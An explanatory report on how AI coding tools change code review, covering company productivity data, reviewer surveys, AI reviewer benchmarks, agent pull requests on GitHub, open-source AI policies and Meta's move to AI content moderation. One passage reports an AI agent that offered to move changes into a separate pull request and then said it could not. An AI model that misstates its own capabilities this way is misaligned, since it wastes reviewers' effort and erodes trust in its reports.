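The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects before they reach users. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. Junior programmers learn from the comments they receive and from seeing how more experienced colleagues solve problems. A colleague who has read a change can also repair it when its author is away. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) adds that programmers keep to higher standards when they know a colleague will review their work.

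Most review comments are about defects, at least at Meta. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 2,000 human review comments by topic. The model classified 44.4% as correctness and reliability, 19.1% as security and only 3.6% as design. The sample included only comments that led to a code change, so it leaves out those that merely taught the author something.

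An AI reviewer can serve some of these purposes better than others. If it finds a bug, the code improves as much as if a colleague had found it, but no colleague has learned how the new code works.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

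Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters had opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started at different times. In its basic form, the model is

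$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta \, \text{Adopted}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that developer's usual level, and $\gamma_t$ is the effect of anything that influenced everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure from management. $\text{Adopted}_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of AI, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. If output rose by 30% for a new user and by 10% for the comparison group, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

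The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in early 2026 that all developers shared, and it is unclear from the data how much of that rise was due to AI. The average gain from adoption is also uncertain. Estimates from other methods ranged from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

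Reviewers received more pull requests, and longer ones. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

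The company dealt with much of the extra load by reviewing less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. He and colleagues distinguish reviews that include a written comment from silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

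These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. The table converts them into counts, with the early 2025 total set to 100, and assumes that the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same periods.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
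| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and to have approved most of the additional code silently.

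A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read the code. Half of all pull requests already got silent approval before the target, and a small, correct change may need no comment. By 2026 an AI reviewer had often commented first, so a person may have had less to add. But the pull requests had also become longer, which should have given reviewers more to write about. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in public projects, too, people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved more and commented less over time.

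Reviewers at the company did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The thinner reviews are therefore more likely due to the volume of code than to trust in AI.

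The careful comparison between developers covers how much they produced, but not how the company reviewed it. Automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. The fall in human review also reflects the company's decision late in the period to let AI approve some pull requests.

Without that choice, more code would probably have queued for review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests fell back sooner because more of them skipped this queue, not because reviewers worked through it faster.

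Meta has the same problem. According to Adams and colleagues, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, the average human-submitted change more than doubled in length, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In response, Meta began sorting changes by risk, and software now approves many low-risk ones without a human reviewer.

### What the flat revert rate leaves open

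If reviewers let more broken code through, developers should have to make more reverts, which are pull requests that cancel earlier changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company with the doubling target.

He and colleagues also checked whether pull request authors had to repair AI-written code more often. Within seven days of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one that added a new feature, so they were apparently just busier, not fixing more defects. The half-point difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

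He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. That seems right, but their data could still hide a decline for several reasons:

- A constant share of a larger total means more failures. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, an unchanged revert rate would mean 3.1 times as many reverts.
- Developers don't revert every faulty change. They may repair it instead, especially if AI makes repairs cheap. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of this may be due to AI tools, which write more standard titles and so make fixes easier to count. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones.
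- The check on later repairs counted only fixes by the original author within two weeks. It missed bugs that a colleague fixed or that surfaced months later.
- Developers may have used AI, or labelled their work as AI-written, mainly for safer changes.
- Neither measure covers code that works but is hard to understand or change.

Revert rates also don't measure whether programmers still learn from review. A company could lose all the training and shared knowledge that review provides and keep the same revert rate for years.

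### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company where nearly everyone has AI tools, choosing most of them for their heavy review load. They then surveyed a random sample in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of the people they contacted.

Some questions were about how review had changed since authors began to use AI. Only people who had worked as developers before then could answer them, and most of these questions went to a random subset of that group. Each row of the table is therefore based on about 280 to 320 answers, except the row on keeping up, which has 825.

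| Change since authors began to use AI | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on matters such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
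| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked the context I needed | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows some improvements. AI readily writes pull request descriptions, and reviewers found them lacking context less often than before. Respondents also less often saw the same mistakes repeated across pull requests.

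Mentoring is being lost partly because of how authors now respond to review comments. A senior reviewer used to explain a problem to a junior colleague, who fixed it and remembered it. Some authors now give the comment to their AI tool and send back the result. One interviewee said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". Reviewers also find it harder to decide how closely to read. They used to look less closely at code from colleagues with a good record, but that record is less informative if they can't tell how much of the code the colleague wrote or read.

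Half of respondents agreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. Slightly more agreed (43%) than disagreed (38%) that it had become less useful for keeping up with how the company's code works. Only 8% of all respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code became common, so the survey provides little information about the newcomers who would have gained most from mentoring.

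These answers rely on people's memories of how review used to be, and those who find it frustrating may have been more likely to respond. The interviewees often described a worse situation than the survey respondents. Several complained that authors ignored their comments, while the survey respondents said this now happened less often. People who review heavily may bear more of the burden, in which case company-wide averages understate their share.

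### AI that reviews code

Newman and colleagues found no sign that reviewers who use AI keep up more easily. None of their four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

AI probably didn't cause that extra difficulty, since overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. Those who adopted it might have been even further behind without it, so the result doesn't show that AI fails to help. Of those asked, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Reviewers can still fall behind when AI shortens each review if the number of reviews grows.

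Some of the time saved goes into checking the AI's comments. Respondents reported three problems that came up at least half the time: 54% said the AI missed important issues, 53% said its comments were too long or complicated, and 46% worried that, after relying on AI, they had not read the code closely enough themselves.

AI reviewers catch many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half, which were discovered only after merging. In its first five comments on each pull request, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of all the bugs and 64.2% of those that human reviewers had missed. The best result had been 47.7% five months earlier.

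The same models did up to 25.5% worse on code from a large company. In that code, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to know how the rest of the system worked or run the code.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and AI together would catch 82.1% of bugs, a figure they calculated rather than measured. They took the 50% that people had caught, a share the researchers fixed when they assembled the test, and added the 64.2% of the other half that the AI caught. This assumes that people review as carefully with AI as they did without it. If they start to rely on the AI and stop looking for bugs, the combined catch rate falls towards the AI's own 71.9%.

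The test also doesn't measure false objections. Opus 5 left about six comments on each pull request, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. Someone still has to decide which of the other comments are worth acting on.

### Is higher-level review a gain or a retreat?

On the optimistic interpretation, AI now finds the small mistakes, so people can concentrate on whether a change solves the right problem in a sensible way. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described this. Yang and colleagues' results also support dividing the work between people and AI, because human reviewers were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

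But reviewers may also be focusing on the design because they no longer have time to read the code line by line. The survey supports this explanation too, since people who said their reviews had become less thorough than they wanted far outnumbered those who said the opposite. Someone who had freely chosen to leave the details to AI would have less reason to regret it.

A real move to higher-level review should also produce comments, because a reviewer who objects to the design of a change has to write that down. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by nearly half. Most of the extra code there received neither line-by-line nor higher-level criticism. Reviewers may have saved their comments for the most important pull requests, which would be a sensible use of limited time, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

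Some of the design work that reviewers now do also used to happen before code was submitted. In the survey, 44% said authors now discussed design with them less before submitting code, and 20% disagreed. Authors can have AI build a version in an afternoon and let the reviewer judge the result. This wastes less work than it used to, because AI also makes it easy to start again. But the reviewer has to assess the design and the code at the same time, often in a larger pull request.

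Whether people can safely leave the details to AI depends on the AI. At Meta, 25.5% of the AI reviewer's comments concerned correctness and 2.0% concerned security, both far below the shares for human reviewers. Best practices accounted for 30.8% and design for 16.2%. These figures suggest that the tool was not directing code authors' attention to the problems that human reviewers would be leaving to it. They don't show how many bugs it missed, because a tool that found every bug and also posted hundreds of style tips would have similar percentages.

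Over the longer term, reviewers may need to read the details to judge the design. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of how AI affects review from blog posts and Reddit threads by people in the industry. One of its propositions is that focusing on intent and architecture adds to "comprehension debt", meaning code that the team owns but no longer understands, even when reviewers pay close attention.

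One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the change. To catch it in review, someone would have needed to know how the mail view depended on the changed code. Programmers learn about such dependencies partly by reading their colleagues' changes line by line.

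The theory summarizes what practitioners believe, and nobody has tested it. Reviewers were divided on whether they can keep up with the code, which suggests that any loss of understanding is not yet obvious to most of them. So higher-level review can benefit experienced people who already know the system and have a good AI reviewer. The evidence that volume has forced reviewers into higher-level review is stronger, because it includes records of what they did as well as what they say.

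### What reviewers find most useful

Newman and colleagues also asked respondents which remedies helped. The table lists the highest-ranked changes to how the organization works, with the share who had used each one or seen it used, and the share who named it among the two most helpful.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own code before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
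| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Pull requests must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| The company improves how it assigns reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| The system blocks pull requests that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |

People are more likely to recommend strategies they have seen, which puts rare ones at a disadvantage. Only 12% had seen training or dedicated knowledge-sharing sessions, yet 10% named these among the most helpful strategies. More had seen meetings and messages about good review habits (22%), but only 3% put them in their top two.

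In a separate ranking of ways to use AI, the clear favourite was having authors run an AI review before they ask a colleague for one. Running several AI reviewers or several rounds on the same pull request came second. To manage their own attention, reviewers favoured concentrating on certain parts of a pull request, setting aside more time, and limiting themselves to a smaller area of the code. The differences between these three were too small to rank them reliably.

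The top strategies in the table return work to the code's author. This makes sense when reviewers are scarce, and the author is the one who knows what they asked the AI to do. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes similar rules in developers' online discussions, including one team's refusal to review pull requests of 500 lines or more.

These rankings reflect reviewers' preferences and don't measure whether the strategies reduce errors. Meta has tested something close to the second strategy. Its software uses the author's conversation with the AI to infer what the author wanted, then scores how far the code departs from that, from 0 to 100. Authors who saw the score reduced it by about 6 points more between one version of a change and the next than authors who didn't. But the authors who saw it had chosen to use a new interface, so they may have been more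 careful anyway.

Meta also went further than the reviewers' first choice and let some authors merge code they had reviewed themselves with AI support, without a colleague's prior approval. Developers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones, even though the scheme was meant for changes in which the software had found few concerns. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to a self-reviewed change. The higher rate may reflect only a few reverts, since just 78 authors a week were completing self-reviews by late spring 2026.

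## Code written by AI agents on GitHub: who reviews it and how closely

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes, called pull requests. The maintainers who decide which changes to accept are often volunteers, and many of the pull requests they receive come from strangers. AI agents now write some of these requests, and they write them faster than maintainers can check them. Projects that fall behind mostly can't hire more reviewers or move people from other work, as a company can.

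### How agents submit code

Someone gives an agent a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and opens a pull request on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. A maintainer can then comment, ask for changes, merge the code or close the request.

Who controls a pull request depends on the agent. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Copilot and Devin submit code under bot accounts, while the person who runs Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually controls the merge. A maintainer who runs one of these three can merge its code without asking anyone else.

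*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in under two months. Much of the research on pull requests by AI agents uses the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 projects (*VeeReview*, 2026). The data come from 2025, so most of the findings below describe agents that are at least a year old.

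### What the 61% figure leaves out

In May 2026, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, reported that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review. All came from projects in the AIDev dataset with at least 100 GitHub stars. AI did all the recorded reviewing for another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) gives 61% as the share without a human review, but that figure leaves out the pull requests that only AI reviewed.

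This figure alone doesn't show whether maintainers review agents' code less often than people's. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's requests in projects that had both. The table gives shares of all requests in those projects, calculated from the study's counts.

| Recorded review | Agents' requests (9,616) | People's requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
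| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, agents' requests were slightly more likely than people's to be reviewed. At least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where about 74% of agents' requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues don't explain why, but some of these projects may have only one active developer and nobody else to review requests.

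The agents' and people's pull requests differed more clearly in who reviewed them. Among pull requests that were reviewed, people working without AI reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's. The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the agents' pull requests may have been simpler.

Someone may have looked at the code even when there is no record of a review. Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone silently approved it. The person who ran the agent may also have checked its work before or after it opened the request. In a separate set of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' requests were examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's requests were examined only by their author. Agents' code gets more or less independent review than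 people's depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, and the paper suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", who seem to run many agents at once.

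### Is review getting weaker?

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. This drop is encouraging, and it suggests the 61% figure is dated as well as misleading.

*Habituation at the Gate* reports that reviewers approved agents' code more often and commented on it less over time, which seems to suggest that they were checking it less closely. Between the earlier and later halves of 400 regular reviewers' reviews of agents' code, the share that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Most reviews contain only comments and do neither.) Approval of people's code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However,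 the agents may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out.

The two results could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposites. More pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough. The periods also barely overlap, since the reviewers' data run from January to July 2025 and the fall in unreviewed requests began around the end of that period.

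### When a comment is an instruction

A person's comment on an agent's pull request is weaker evidence of review than a comment on a colleague's, because it may only tell the agent to rerun a test or fix the formatting. Duma and colleagues classified 26% of people's comments on agents' requests as instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on people's requests. Excluding these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 requests from agents and 74 per 100 requests from people. Many of the remaining comments are replies such as "thanks" and "done".

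Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found a similar pattern in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Questions and other attempts to understand the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% of those on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (32.6% compared with 11.7%).

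A reviewer who gives an agent an instruction may still have read its code carefully. For example, a reviewer might tell the agent to handle an empty file after noticing that the code doesn't. But a count of comments can't distinguish that reviewer from one who only saw a failed test and told the agent to fix it.

Review conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, at about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. Agents often reply, and sometimes the reply creates more work. In one conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The frustrated reviewer asked it to mention such limits before making an offer.

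The extra discussion did not obviously lead to more fixes. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led directly to a related code change, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. This gap probably overstates how badly agents respond to review comments, because Zhong and colleagues counted a change only if the project merged the pull request. If maintainers reject more of the agents' pull requests, the agents' figure will be lower even if the agents make every correction reviewers ask for.

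### Merge rates after AI and human review

Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45% of the 281 agent pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They conclude that AI can't effectively replace human reviewers, which may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it.

Maintainers choose which pull requests to spend time on, whereas AI reviewers often comment automatically. If nobody wants a pull request, it may therefore receive only AI comments and then go unmerged for the same reason. Pull requests with only AI reviews were also twice as likely to be still open (20% compared with 10%). Excluding open pull requests, the merge rates are 56% for those with only AI reviews and 76% for the comparison group.

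The comparison also covers only requests with comments but no formal verdict, because the AI reviewers never approved a request or formally asked for changes. This excludes 653 requests with human involvement, and including them could raise or lower the human merge rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noisy AI comments. Of the 98 pull requests that maintainers closed without merging after an AI-only review, 60% had comments that the researchers classified as mostly noise, based largely on keywords for serious problems. But they didn't examine the AI comments on the 127 merged requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy.

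Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests written by agents and found a clear failure by the agent in 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible explanation. Among 364 merged requests, 79% showed no round of feedback and revision and no edits by the reviewer.

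### Why studies disagree about acceptance

Some studies find that maintainers accept agents' code less often than people's, while others find the opposite for certain agents. Many of these studies use the AIDev dataset, but they select different parts of it.

The acceptance rate a study finds depends heavily on which agents it samples, even if maintainers treat every pull request the same way. In Peralta and colleagues' data, projects merged about 71% of closed pull requests from Codex and Cursor, 61% from Claude Code, 59% from Copilot and 54% from Devin.

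Who submits the code may explain part of this difference. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether code was merged, for both agents' and people's code. Agent submissions include those from a maintainer who runs Codex on their own project and merges the result, and those from a stranger whose agent sends unrequested changes. One study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing pull requests from the same people in the same projects, and it found that those written with Claude Code were still merged less often. However, people may give Claude Code different tasks from those they do themselves.

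The size of the gap between agents and people also depends on which step researchers measure. *Merged, Not Measured* looked at changes meant to make software faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's. Projects then merged nearly equal shares of the approved changes, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's.

These rates don't measure the quality of the merged code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's code about half as often as code written by people and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. Yet Peralta and colleagues found visible human involvement in only one of the 167 merged Codex pull requests in their sample. Code with little recorded review is therefore not always reverted more often, perhaps because the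 people running Codex check its work before anyone else sees it. But many defects never lead to a revert, as is also the case inside companies.

### Does an AI label make reviewers more careful?

GitHub records can't show how closely someone read a change. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, and the researchers had added faults. The researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so differences in the code itself can't explain the results.

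Participants looked at labelled code for longer, spending about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage (33% more) and 15 extra seconds on a complex 25-line one (60% more). The label made little difference on very short passages. Participants' eye movements, which tend to be shorter when people read in detail, did not change in length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough.

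That conclusion relies heavily on eye movements as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who spends longer on the same lines may be thinking harder about them, but the researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. The label also gave participants the prompt, which fourteen said they used either to check whether the code did what was asked or to understand it. Some of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from distrust of AI.

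In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### What reviewers ask of contributors

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. The table compares their answers about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

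| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers are self-reports. In the eye-tracking experiment, many participants also said they read AI code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not confirm it.

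In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which uses the same survey, Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that a poorly prepared pull request leaves to the reviewer. If the contributor doesn't explain why the change is needed, test it or agree to maintain it, the reviewer has to take on that work or reject the change. Respondents wanted AI-written changes to be small and have a clear purpose, with evidence beyond the project's automated tests and a person who answers questions. They did not want to reject AI code outright.

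Some projects have begun to set rules for AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of 2,000 popular GitHub projects and added those of 36 well-known projects and organizations. Of these 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds require substantial human involvement, such as understanding, testing and being able to explain the code. Forty-nine percent require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43% make contributors responsible for what they submit.

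Projects have conflicting rules on disclosing AI use. The Kafka project asks contributors to credit the AI tool in a note attached to the code, while Requests, a popular Python library, tells them to remove any such credit and take ownership of every line. Maintainers have no reliable way to check whether contributors are honest about using AI.

Twenty-eight percent of the policies, including many that allow AI-written code, forbid AI-written comments and discussion. This makes sense if maintainers use the discussion to find out whether the contributor understands the change, because they can't learn that from answers pasted from an agent.

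### Who pays for the review

Checking a bad request can take longer than generating it, so projects increasingly try to make contributors do more of the work first. Hora and colleagues found that the most common defence, appearing 91 times, was to close low-quality AI requests with little or no review. Banning users appeared 39 times and forbidding fully autonomous agents 26 times. The Kilo Code project asks contributors to keep no more than three requests open at once. Vitest, a testing tool, labels requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a person responds.

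These rules protect maintainers' time, but they can turn away useful contributors. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes newcomers' pull requests that are mostly AI-generated, and PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who isn't already a collaborator. A newcomer who used AI carefully has no track record to distinguish them from one who used it carelessly. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which AI-generated contributions were associated with an 18% fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors, compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected.

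It is too early to say whether the rules reduce maintainers' workload. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated policy files, of which 84 were new in 2026 and half had already changed at least once. They studied what the policies require, not whether contributors comply.

People also keep working on agents' code after it is merged. They made 88% of the later modifications, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). That figure counts original contributors and maintainers together, so it is unclear whether the people the rules make responsible for AI code are the ones who look after it.

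## Content moderators who move from judging posts to checking AI decisions

Social media platforms receive far more posts than people can check. Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and they used to do this mainly by judging flagged posts one at a time. AI now makes more of these decisions, while moderators increasingly handle appeals and hard cases, label posts for testing the AI, and audit samples of its decisions.

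### One post, before and after

In the older arrangement, software and users flag posts, which wait in a queue. A moderator opens the next one, decides which rule it breaks, if any, and removes it or leaves it up. A former Facebook moderator explains in *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, that this can mean watching a video to the end to find exactly where it breaks the rules. Even in this arrangement, software removes some posts by itself, but doubtful ones go to a person.

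Suppose a local journalist posts a video of people injured in an explosion, and a user reports it as graphic violence. (The video is invented, but the steps are based on descriptions from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and on reports about the company.) In the older arrangement, a moderator would then watch the video. In the newer one, a language model assesses the report, fails to classify the video as news, and removes it before a moderator sees it. If the model had classified the video as harmless with high confidence, it could have taken the video out of the review queue, which Meta already lets its models do, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

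If a journalist appeals the removal of a video and the appeal reaches a moderator, the moderator reviews a video the AI has already judged to be a violation and either confirms the removal or restores it. That decision may also help train a later model. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A journalist in the EU who loses the appeal can still go to an outside dispute body.

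A reviewer could also see the video by chance, because Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. Their work is still close to the old job, but their labels affect how Meta rates its moderation rather than what happens to the journalist's video.

### Meta's plan

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors for moderation. The company expects the AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

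Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions". Its two examples of such decisions are reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Neither example covers an appeal over a single removed post, like the journalist's. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids large platforms to decide such appeals solely by automated means.

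Before Meta lets a model make real decisions, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It says it deploys a model only if it consistently does better than current methods. This test is sensible, but if it treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, it can't detect mistakes that they share with the model. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions probably shares some of their mistakes. Meta will also eventually need to replace its experienced reviewers, and people have usually gained that experience in the kind of job it is cutting.

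Meta claims that in early tests, AI caught more than twice as much content offering or seeking sex as its review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta reports smaller gains in tests since March, with its models making 13% fewer errors than people and catching 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The early results may have come from the areas where AI helped most.

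The only evidence here that Meta's AI moderates better than its human reviewers comes from Meta itself. The company has given percentage improvements without the underlying error rates, so "13% fewer" errors could mean a drop from 10 per 100 decisions to 8.7 or from 1 to 0.87. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the plan's potential but urge Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

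Meta did not say how many contractors would lose their jobs. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that the company employs thousands of them around the world. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that some are employed through companies such as Accenture.

By June, Meta had sped up its plan. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI handled half of Meta's review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder, summarizing the same report, says the target applied only to some types of content.

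AI can handle 90% of tasks without replacing 90% of staff, despite Hutchinson's headline. If AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 90%, humans go from handling 50 of every 100 tasks to 10, a drop of 80%. But the remaining tasks should be harder, and if each takes three times as long as the average task did before, human working time falls by only 40%.

Some employees think the change is too fast. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout. This is an anonymous opinion, but it is consistent with Meta's figures, since a model that makes fewer mistakes than people can still make many.

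### TikTok's cuts

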